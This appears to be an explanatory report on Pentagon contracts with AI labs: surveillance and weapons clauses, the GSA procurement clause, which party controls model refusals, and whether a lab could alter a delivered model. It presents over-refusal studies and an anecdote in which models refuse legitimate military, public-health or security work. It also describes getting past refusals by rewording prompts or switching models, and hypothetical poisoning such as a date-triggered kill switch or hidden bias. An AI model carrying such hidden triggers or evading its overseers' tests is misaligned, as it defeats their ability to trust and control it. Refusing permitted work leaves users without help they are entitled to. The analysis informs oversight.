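Under the original surveillance language, the Pentagon's handling of private information for intelligence would comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several other laws and orders. These include the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities. The contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Monitoring within the limits of those authorities would apparently remain allowed.

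OpenAI and the Pentagon revised this part within days. The new language, which OpenAI published on March 2, forbids the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It adds that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This addresses the gap Amodei had pointed out a few days earlier. OpenAI did not announce a similar change to the language on weapons.

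### Do OpenAI's terms add anything to the law?

OpenAI has argued that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract made this explicit. It also says that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon would therefore still have to meet the current standards if it or Congress later relaxed the rules.

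The published language supports this last claim only in part. It cites Directive 3000.09 by date, which is a good reason to think the contract fixes that version. But it cites the executive order only by number, and elsewhere it refers to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives" without dates. A court might read these undated references as meaning the rules in force when someone uses the model. The sentence on human control is also undated, even though the department can change its own policy without Congress. Other parts of the contract might settle the point, but OpenAI has not published them.

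A contract clause that only repeats the law forbids nothing new, but it can give a lab a remedy. If the Pentagon used a model illegally, the government would be violating a duty to the public, and without such a clause the lab might have no claim of its own. The clause lets the lab treat the violation as a breach of contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate its agreement.

Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater" in an internal memo reported on by The Information, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, and he reportedly wrote the memo before OpenAI published its revision. He was also referring more to technical safeguards than to contract wording. OpenAI relies heavily on those safeguards, including running the model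 only in the cloud and keeping its own staff involved, to argue that its limits will hold.

Based on its wording alone, the February agreement put few if any limits on the Pentagon beyond those already in law and Pentagon policy. The March revision probably added a new limit on surveillance, but the weapons language still depends on rules that the Pentagon largely writes itself.

### One request under three wordings

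In a hypothetical case, an analyst's unit has legally bought a data broker's location records for 200,000 phones in an American city near a naval base. The analyst wants to find people who may be passing information to a foreign government, and asks the model to work out where each phone's owner lives, works and worships. The unit's lawyers have approved the project.

Under a flat ban on mass surveillance of Americans, like the one Anthropic wanted to keep, the request breaks the contract. The lawyers' approval makes no difference, because the ban applies even if the surveillance is legal. If the analyst asked about twelve named suspects instead, Anthropic and the Pentagon might reasonably disagree about whether that was "mass" surveillance. The ban could also block a project that most people would consider justified, such as a search for a spy when there are no other leads.

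Under a ban tied to existing law, the analyst could probably go ahead. OpenAI's original language required compliance with the listed authorities and with Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The unit can cite such a purpose and its lawyers' advice to argue that the monitoring is not "unconstrained", even though it covers 200,000 phones whose owners are mostly under no suspicion.

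OpenAI's March revision makes the same request much harder to defend because it specifically mentions commercially acquired data. The Pentagon could still argue that the new sentence, which opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", bans only surveillance that the law already prohibits. But that reading would leave the reference to bought data with almost no effect, and courts generally try to avoid interpretations that make part of a contract pointless. The unit might do better to argue that it was looking for foreign agents and was not deliberately tracking the other phone owners, but this argument would also be weak because the unit asked for a profile of every owner.

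Under an "any lawful use" clause, the analyst may proceed if the project is legal. The lab would have no contractual ground to object, even if it thought the request dangerous or wrong. If the unit had no legitimate intelligence purpose, the project might be illegal, and the clause would then not cover it. In practice, the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether the project was legal, and the lab might never hear about it.

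The three wordings also differ in what happens when the rules change. If Congress required a warrant for such purchases and the unit did not have one, all three would forbid the request. If the Pentagon instead dropped its requirement for a foreign intelligence purpose, the flat ban would still apply, while the "any lawful use" clause would automatically permit more. The result under a ban tied to existing law would depend on whether the contract had locked in the older rule, as OpenAI says its contract does.

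None of these wordings determines whether the model will produce the profiles, and the Pentagon has treated refusals as a separate matter. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes records showing that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon later called these records drafts released by mistake.

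### Google, xAI and the May 1 agreements

OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. It is unclear whether other labs received them. Google agreed in April to let the military use Gemini for classified work. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, describes an agreement that covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and notes that the detailed terms were not public.

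If those exclusions bind the Pentagon, Google got roughly what the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. If they only state the two sides' intentions, or rule out only uses that are already illegal, Google's terms are closer to those in OpenAI's original agreement. A secondhand summary isn't enough to determine which reading is right.

Even less is public about xAI's terms. Its Grok model was in use on Maven by September, so the company must have accepted some terms for classified work, either with the Pentagon or with Palantir. In February, Hegseth referred to vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He may have meant xAI among others, but he named no one in the court's account.

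A contract could also require a lab to adjust its safety settings when the Pentagon asks. This would go further than an "any lawful use" clause, because the lab would have to help remove technical obstacles as well as refrain from objecting. Neither Google nor xAI has released the contract text that would show whether it accepted such a requirement.

The same problem affects the agreements with eight companies that the Pentagon announced on May 1, including Google, OpenAI and xAI's parent, SpaceX. The Pentagon named the companies and the classified networks, but outsiders have had to infer most of the terms. In October, Toh and Mullins wrote only that the Pentagon's deals with other AI firms "appear to" give it more control over how it uses their models.

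The eight agreements probably do not all have the same effect, because some of the companies mainly run data centers. If AWS agreed to any lawful use of its cloud, that alone would not cancel a lab's restrictions on a model running there. The Pentagon would still need the lab's permission, either directly or through an integrator.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that agencies across the government can use, tried to write a similar rule for its own contracts. Its March 6 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's "discretionary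 policies".

GSA said this second rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. A supplier would still have had to remove a filter that blocked requests under its usage policy, or rewrite a system prompt that instructed the model to decline them. But a refusal the lab had trained into the model could apparently stay, even if it enforced the same policy.

The draft dealt with supply chains more directly than Hegseth's memorandum did. It overrode any conflicting terms from the contractor or from a "service provider". It defined a service provider as a company that provides, operates or licenses the AI system without being a party to the government's contract. It also made the contractor responsible for the service provider's compliance, so a lab's filter could have put an integrator in breach even though the integrator did not control the filter.

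Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a narrower version on June 17. GSA dropped both the license for any lawful purpose and the rule against refusals, according to a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Under the revised clause, the government could use the system only for the purposes set out in the contract or order, and could expect only commercially available features. The lawyers still advised contractors to record cases in which models declined government requests, as evidence of the technical constraints they faced.

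GSA issued a final version around the start of October, and it took effect on October 19. It is a "class deviation", an exception to normal purchasing rules that GSA can use without waiting for a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes since June and does not report that the lawful-purpose license or the rule against refusals were restored. The government may suspend its use of a model at any time. Contractors must report, within seven days, any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints.

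The final clause takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. That rule would have affected usage policies far more under the March draft, which gave the government a right to every lawful use. If the final clause contains no such right, a lab's ban on a particular use may not conflict with it.

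Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a language model, but only if those companies handle government data. Nvidia argued for this approach during the consultation, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The clause would normally cover a cloud provider that processes an agency's prompts, but it might not cover a lab that hands over a finished model and never sees the prompts, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon.

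GSA's clause applies to purchases made through GSA, which can include some by the Pentagon. It does not apply to contracts the Pentagon makes directly, such as Palantir's contract for Maven. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts in an update scheduled for November 6, and its contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. When the clause was issued, no date had been set for the formal rulemaking, which is to include another round of public comments.

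## Which party can turn a model's refusals on or off?

Every party in the chain can cause a refusal, and on most routes no single party can remove them all. The lab trains the model, which determines how the model itself responds. Whoever runs the servers can add or remove filters around it. The integrator writes the model's instructions and often chooses the model, while the government decides what each user may see. If a lab has trained its model to refuse to help with air strikes, an integrator such as Palantir can't turn that refusal off directly, but it can reword the instructions or switch to another model.

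### Where a refusal can come from

Most refusals start in training. The lab gives the model examples of good answers, or scores the answers it produces, and adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. If the examples and scores favor declining requests for help with violence, the model will tend to decline them. The model contains no list of forbidden topics that an engineer could edit.

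Refusals also depend partly on chance. Anthropic explained in its complaint that Claude samples its responses from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different replies. A model may refuse a borderline request once and answer it on the next try. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, a person familiar with the Pentagon's talks with the labs said that the companies don't fully understand how their models will respond in certain scenarios, or why.

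Changing behavior that a model learned in training requires changing its weights. The lab normally does this, but anyone who has the weights and the skill can retrain a model to refuse less. An integrator that builds on an open-weight model such as Llama doesn't need the lab's help. A cloud provider that hosts a closed model also has the weights on its machines, though its agreement with the lab presumably forbids altering them.

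The lab can train a separate variant of its model for a government agency. The agency reports which refusals get in the way of its work, and the lab decides which to remove. An agency that is an important customer has a lot of influence over that decision, but the lab still does the training.

A safety classifier is a program outside the model that scores how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the program can block the request or withhold the answer. Whoever runs the classifier, which could be the lab or the cloud provider, can move the threshold or switch the program off without changing the model's weights. OpenAI says that for its classified Pentagon work it runs the "safety stack" itself, including the classifiers, and updates them.

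Claude Gov had a much weaker version of this layer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitoring program only recorded a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The program couldn't block anything or affect the model's behavior, so it couldn't have caused a refusal.

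The integrator usually writes the system prompt, sometimes together with military staff who build their own assistants. A system prompt can easily make a model more restrictive. For example, a model instructed to answer only from the attached reports should decline a general question about bridge construction that it would otherwise answer.

Loosening a model's refusals through the system prompt is harder. If the prompt explains that the users are authorized military planners, the model may discuss air strikes with them even if it wouldn't with an anonymous member of the public. But this works only as far as the lab has trained the model to consider such context. If the lab trained it to decline a request no matter who asks, the explanation should make little difference. The system prompt also has no effect on a separate classifier unless someone has set up the classifier to consider it.

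The integrator also decides what tools the model can use, for example to search a database or pass a draft order to another program. A model that is not connected to the strike-planning software cannot enter a plan there, however it was trained. If it replies "I can't do that," the user might mistake the missing connection for a refusal on principle.

Switching models is the integrator's most powerful option, because it replaces the trained behavior and often the classifiers too. Palantir's customers can also do this, since their administrators decide which model families are available. But the new model may differ in more than its refusals. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which models chose military actions. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Google's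 Gemini-2.5. Because the models are old and the crises were simulated, these figures are weak evidence about current products. They do suggest that an integrator that changes models to avoid refusals could also change the advice its users receive about civilians.

The government normally sets user permissions, which determine who may see which intelligence or approve which action, and the integrator's software enforces them. An analyst without access to a certain drone feed won't get an answer that depends on it.

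A request has to get through all of these layers, so one party can block it alone. If a party removes one block, another layer may still stop the request.

### A refused targeting request

Suppose an analyst using Maven in 2025, when it ran on Claude, asked which of three bridges to strike first to delay an enemy brigade, and received a single sentence declining to help choose targets. The wording of this hypothetical refusal is realistic for a public model. Biddle described asking the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritize targets for drone strikes and receiving a reply that began "I can't provide a prioritization scheme".

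The analyst can see the question and the reply, and perhaps nothing else. The obvious first step is to ask again. If the second attempt works, the model's training probably caused the first failure, because a permission setting or a missing tool would normally cause the same failure every time. Rewording the question, for instance to ask which crossing the brigade depends on most, might get a useful answer but wouldn't fix the problem for the next analyst.

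The unit's administrators can check whether the analyst's account has access to the relevant reports and whether a colleague with wider permissions gets the same reply. If someone in the unit built the assistant, that person can read its instructions. They may find a line such as "do not recommend targets" that an officer added during testing and forgot about, and could then solve the problem in a minute by deleting it.

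If the unit finds nothing, Palantir is best placed to investigate, because its software assembles the model's input. Cleared Palantir staff with access to that input could resend it, changing one part at a time. If the refusal disappears when they remove Palantir's own instructions, those instructions caused it, and Palantir can rewrite them. If it disappears only when they use a different model, the cause is probably Claude's training. Palantir could then explain in the input who the users are and why they need the answer, or send targeting questions to the other model.

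The cloud provider can check whether the request reached the model. If the provider runs its own filter, it can also check whether the filter stopped the request, and can change the filter's setting. It may have to rely on error codes for these checks, because Palantir's usual terms bar the staff of outside hosts from seeing customers' prompts.

Anthropic trained the model but would know the least about this refusal. The court found it undisputed that the company cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. Someone would have to send it a description of the problem or an unclassified question that produced the same refusal. Anthropic could then test the question on its own copy of the model, suggest better wording for the system prompt, or train a new version that answers such questions. A new version would take much longer to reach the analyst than a change to the system prompt, because the cloud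 provider and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before use.

The Pentagon has no direct control over Claude's training, but it can tell Palantir to change the instructions or the model, within the limits of its contract. It can also ask Anthropic for a variant that refuses less, or add the bridge question to the tests that a new model has to pass.

OpenAI would have more to do if the model were a ChatGPT model run under the arrangement OpenAI has described for its own agreement with the Pentagon. A classifier that OpenAI runs might have blocked the bridge request, and OpenAI could correct that without training a new model. Palantir might not be able to tell the classifier's refusal from the model's own unless OpenAI labeled it. It is not clear that the ChatGPT models on Maven run under the same arrangement.

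In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) warn that a military may be unable to reconstruct why a supplier's system refused or suppressed an answer. They want the state to own the refusal logic, the choice of model for each task and the logs, and to treat commercial models as replaceable parts. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments. A government could take over the system prompt, the classifiers and the routing between models, but this would not remove a refusal that the lab trained into the weights. The government would have to route those requests to another model.

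### Claude Gov and the CDC's refusals

Most of the public information about Claude Gov's behavior comes from Anthropic. When it announced the models, Anthropic said they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". In its complaint it went further, saying Claude Gov is less prone to refuse requests "prohibited in the civilian context", such as handling classified documents, military operations and threat analysis. It also says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. Anthropic has an interest in looking both useful to the military and careful, and it has not published refusal rates that would let outsiders check either claim.

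Anthropic's January 2026 constitution describes how Claude should behave, and the company uses it in training. It covers the general-access Claude models, so it cannot show how Anthropic trained Claude Gov to respond to a request about a strike.

Claude Gov's training might have led it to decline some requests for the two uses that Anthropic's contract terms always prohibited, but no published test shows how often it would have done so.

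The clearest documented case of refusals in government work involves a civilian agency, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, this happened because the CDC was using a general commercial model rather than Claude Gov. The court didn't describe the prompts, but they may have included legitimate public health questions about dangerous diseases, a subject on which a lab has good reason to make a public model cautious.

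Anthropic said that once it learned of the issue, it "worked promptly" with outside partners and the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's mission. But it still described the issue as "almost resolved" in an email during its negotiations with the Pentagon the following winter. The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

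The court does not say which layer caused the refusals or what the companies changed. They might have adjusted a classifier, rewritten a system prompt or moved the CDC to another version of the model. The partners' involvement suggests that Anthropic could not or did not make the whole fix alone, as one would expect when other companies deliver the model.

At the July 30 hearing in Anthropic's lawsuit, the Justice Department's James Harlow argued that the CDC had tried to use Claude for a permitted purpose and a guardrail had stopped it, Roger Parloff reported in the legal publication Lawfare (*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). The Pentagon feared the same thing could happen when the lives of troops and civilians were at risk. Judge Rita Lin replied that the CDC had been using the commercial model, which had restrictions. Harlow answered that the incident still showed a guardrail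 blocking a permitted use.

Harlow also argued that Anthropic could adopt a new policy position and build it into a later model without telling the Pentagon, which cannot take a model apart and inspect it like a rifle. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, responded that this was true of every frontier lab. In its August ruling, the court noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

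The CDC was using the wrong version of Claude for its work, so its experience is poor evidence of how Claude Gov behaves. But it does show that a customer can have permission to do something and still get a refusal, and may find out only when it happens. The concern about hidden restrictions applies mainly to training, because an engineer with access can read a system prompt or check a classifier's settings, but a trained refusal shows up only when someone asks a question that triggers it. The Pentagon's own testing reduces the risk of unexpected refusals, but it cannot cover every question an analyst might ask in a war.

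### Did OpenAI agree to "minimal refusal rates"?

The Pentagon wanted a similar variant from OpenAI, and an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, numbered P00003 and released by the government, suggests how it meant to ask for one. Biddle found that the agreement listed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems among the items OpenAI had to deliver. It defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It didn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing or how low a rate counted as minimal.

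OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this language was in the final contract. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the Pentagon proposed it, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Other evidence, however, suggests that the refusal clause was in the final agreement. OpenAI and the government both signed a separate paper on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked the government for final contracts only, and none of the released documents is labeled a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the document with the refusal clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version.

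The lawyer withdrew that confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. He or she said the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's research chief, suggested the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was or why the government had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Some days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

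The signed paper does not settle the question, because P00003 may have gone through several drafts under the same number. If OpenAI signed a later draft without the clause, the signature could be genuine and the denials still true. The missing final version would show whether that happened. The classified-network agreement of February 27 has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

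The two sides agree that the Pentagon wanted the language, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thought minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off" or models without safety training. These descriptions may conflict less than they seem to. A lab could train a model to answer nearly every military question but still refuse a few requests, such as help with a biological weapon. OpenAI could also supply a model that rarely refuses even if no clause required it to do so.

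### What other labs reportedly changed

Axios reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had "lifted their ordinary safeguards" under agreements that made ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok available on the military's unclassified systems. Axios did not explain which safeguards these were. The labs might have switched off classifiers, supplied different models or waived parts of their usage policies, and only the first two would affect refusals. One of Axios's sources also played down the terms for unclassified work, saying people would mostly be making PowerPoint slides.

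In its April agreement for classified work, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which relayed reporting by The Information. The Jerusalem Post described the obligation as helping to adjust Google's "AI safety settings and filters". OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms.

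If these reports are right, the Pentagon controls refusals on Google's system, while OpenAI controls them on its own. Suppose classifiers on both systems block the analyst's question about the bridges. Google would have to help the Pentagon change the setting, but OpenAI could decide to leave its classifier as it was. The Pentagon could then complain that it was not getting the use it had paid for, or take its business elsewhere, so OpenAI might have less discretion in practice than on paper.

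The word "filters" suggests that Google's promise covers classifiers. It is less clear whether Google may turn down a request it considers dangerous, or whether "safety settings" would include retraining Gemini to refuse less. Retraining is more work than changing a threshold.

### How often do models refuse military requests?

The most direct measurement comes from EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for the military and so has a commercial interest in showing that other models refuse too much. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The main author of the questions had served 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions had to be realistic, common in military work, and likely to make a model refuse.

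The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three of their company's own models. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". When it found one, a separate language model decided whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection or an admission that the model didn't know. A deflection is a vague or generic reply that avoids the question without openly declining. The researchers counted blank replies separately because they thought these probably came from filters outside the model.

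The table gives some of their results as percentages of replies. It omits replies in which the model lacked the information, which were less than 1 percent of each model's replies.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 45.1 |
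| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.2 |

These refusal rates are far higher than an ordinary military user would see, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The differences between models are more informative. An integrator that replaced GPT 5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet would have raised the share of questions answered from about one in 24 to nearly one in two without changing its instructions.

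Whether a model reasons before answering can also affect how often it refuses. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1 percent of the questions when it replied directly and only 16.6 percent when it reasoned first. Someone who turned on reasoning to improve its answers could get many more refusals.

About one in eight replies from Claude 4.5 Sonnet was blank, which gives some idea of how much filters contribute to refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues expected that a supplier could remove such filters fairly easily for a military customer, but that changing the model's own behavior would be much harder. If they are right that filters caused the blank replies, removing the filters would let Claude answer some of those questions, but the model itself might refuse others.

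Their results also show that training a model on military material doesn't by itself stop it from refusing. EdgeRunner built one of its models by training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b further on such material. The original refused 97.0 percent of the veterans' questions, and the military version refused 96.7 percent. A lab that wants a government variant to refuse less has to train it specifically to do so.

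A second test had almost the opposite result. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. One question asked what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The highest refusal rate it lists is 1.7 percent, and several models never refused.

Most of the difference comes from the questions. Johns and colleagues asked about the rules and checked their questions by hand to keep out violent content that might set off a filter. A cautious model will much more readily explain when an attack is lawful than help plan one. DeepSeek R1, for example, answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model, yet it was one of the less reliable models on the multiple-choice test, with refusals in nine of the twelve categories. Some of those refusals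 may have been formatting errors, because the researchers counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal.

Wording affected refusals even on these milder questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". *Defensive Refusal Bias* reports a similar effect in cybersecurity, based on 2,390 real examples from a student network-defense competition. Models refused legitimate requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. The analyst who rewords the question about the bridges therefore has a fair chance of getting an answer.

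FitzGerald and colleagues also found that results varied widely between sets of questions, so a single refusal rate means little without knowing which questions were asked. On 1,500 model-written variations of the veterans' questions, GPT 5.2 answered 15.9 percent and Grok 4 answered 70.6 percent, both well above their scores on the originals. On another set of 1,047 questions written entirely by a model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered only 11.7 percent. Many questions in that set were impossible to answer, such as one about the weaknesses of an unnamed aircraft carrier.

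None of these studies tested Claude Gov or the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that the labs supply to the Pentagon. Emil Michael says Maven's users prefer ChatGPT to Claude, which would be surprising if ChatGPT refused 95 percent of difficult military questions. The Pentagon's version may refuse far less than the public one, or Maven's users may seldom ask anything like the veterans' questions. Running the same 221 questions on the Pentagon's version would help show which is true, but no one has published such a test.

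## Can a lab change or stop a model after it has been delivered?

Anthropic could not alter or shut down a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems after handing it over. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could, then stopped relying on that point in court and argued instead that the danger lay in future versions. Anthropic decides how it trains each new version of Claude, and a military that wants to keep up will need new versions. A lab that runs a model on its own servers has far more control, because it can change the service or cut it off at any time.

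### The Pentagon's claim

Emil Michael made the claim in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, 2026, while he was also negotiating with Anthropic for the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes him as also citing the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights".

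According to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a sensitive foreign operation, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might make Claude stop working. He also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party" with possible hidden biases or backdoors.

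These dangers require different kinds of access. To shut Claude down during an operation, Anthropic would need a login on the servers or a program there that accepted commands from outside. To change the weights, it would have to replace files on those servers. A hidden bias would require no access after delivery, because Anthropic could train it into the model beforehand. The court found that the government's record did not describe, even in general terms, any technical means of creating the backdoors or of disabling Claude during an operation.

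The Pentagon's argument changed within weeks. In a declaration on March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would "alter or even shut off" the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on March 24, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that whether Anthropic had real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would supply a new version that it had secretly trained to behave badly.

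### A hypothetical missile attack

Michael's objection to depending on Anthropic during an operation goes back at least to early December 2025. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Michael was outraged by Dario Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question. The question was whether Anthropic would refuse, because of its ban on autonomous weapons, to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States.

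People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei's answer was to contact Anthropic during the attack and check. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defense. A company spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said every draft of Anthropic's contract language would have allowed missile defense and similar uses. Amodei repeated at a February 24 meeting with Hegseth that Claude could be used to automate missile defense.

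Michael later said that at the December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders wanted a real-time call before any exception. He was probably describing the same conversation. Both sides' accounts could be partly true. Anthropic might have exempted missile defense in its drafts while Amodei suggested a phone call for emergencies the drafts did not cover. A Pentagon official objected to any such arrangement, telling Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

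On a classified network, the call to Amodei would have been only about permission. Anthropic's ban was a contract term and the company had no way to turn Claude off, so Claude would have kept running whether or not Anthropic agreed. If Claude's training had caused it to refuse, Amodei's approval would not have changed its answer. The delay the Pentagon feared would have come from officers waiting for an approval their contract required.

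### Anthropic's sworn reply

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered the technical claim in a declaration filed on March 20. He had earlier spent six years at AWS overseeing AI deployments for government clients, some in classified environments, according to the website AIChief. He declared that once Claude is running on an air-gapped government system managed by a third-party contractor, Anthropic loses all access to it and has no back door, remote kill switch or way to push an unauthorized update. Anthropic staff cannot log in to Pentagon systems, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026).

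A back door is a hidden way into a system that avoids the normal login, and a remote kill switch is a command that shuts the system down from elsewhere. Both require a way for Anthropic to send a signal to the machine running Claude. A command sent from Anthropic's offices would have no ordinary way into an air-gapped network. Even an Anthropic engineer with a security clearance, standing next to the server, would need an account from the contractor or the Pentagon to log in.

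A later declaration by Ramasamy also contradicted what Michael had written about drift. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on the declaration when it described deployed Claude models as static, unable to "degrade or change on [their] own". A new intelligence report that an analyst gives Claude can affect its answer but does not change the model's weights. Claude's answers may still become less useful over time because its training does not cover recent events, which is a reason to replace an old model but does not enable Anthropic to alter it.

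This evidence came from an employee of Anthropic, which benefits from it. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems, so they were well placed to point to a login, a network connection or a remote command if one existed. The court called Anthropic's evidence "unrebutted". The government even relied on Ramasamy's description of how the Pentagon tests new models, although for a different argument.

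AWS could still have stopped Claude by shutting down the servers, Palantir by disconnecting the model from its software, and the Pentagon by telling its staff to stop using it. Anthropic would have needed one of them to act on its behalf. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists AWS as owning 10 percent or more of its stock, but that stake does not let Anthropic give orders to AWS, and AWS would have had its own government business to protect.

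### How an update reaches a classified network

Software companies often fix a program by sending out a small patch, which a phone or laptop may install without asking its owner, but Anthropic cannot update Claude this way. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Anthropic would therefore have to supply a new model even to change how Claude answers questions about one topic.

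Anthropic then gives the new model to the Pentagon or its prime contractor. Because the network is air-gapped, someone has to bring the files in through a controlled transfer, for example on a drive that security staff have checked. The cloud provider and the Pentagon must test and approve the new model before it can be used operationally. The court did not say which Pentagon official gives final approval or how long the process takes.

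The people who run the system must then install the model and connect Palantir's software to it. If they don't, analysts will keep using the old version. Anthropic can therefore offer an update but cannot make the Pentagon use it.

How much this protects the Pentagon depends on what has changed. Suppose Anthropic trained a new version of Claude to decline all questions about which bridge to strike. Testers would notice after trying a few targeting questions. They could reject it and keep the old version, or ask Anthropic to train another.

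A secret change could be much harder to find. Anthropic could in theory train Claude to give slightly worse advice about one country, and testers might miss this unless they asked many questions about that country and compared the answers with other models' answers. It could also train Claude to refuse military questions after a certain date. This would work as a delayed kill switch, even without any connection to Anthropic, if the system prompt included the current date, as many system prompts do. Testers could look for it by changing the date in the prompt, but they cannot try every possible trigger.

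The government presented no evidence that Anthropic had done anything like this. The court found no reason in the record to suspect that it would, and noted that many defense technology suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. It also found that the government had not addressed in its record the Pentagon's ability to test each model before use, or explained there why those tests would fail to detect drift or hidden biases. The examples above suggest some reasons the tests might fail, but those reasons apply to any lab whose model the Pentagon cannot fully inspect.

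The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new models, set by Hegseth, would leave testers less time to look for rare or hidden behavior.

### Two courts on control

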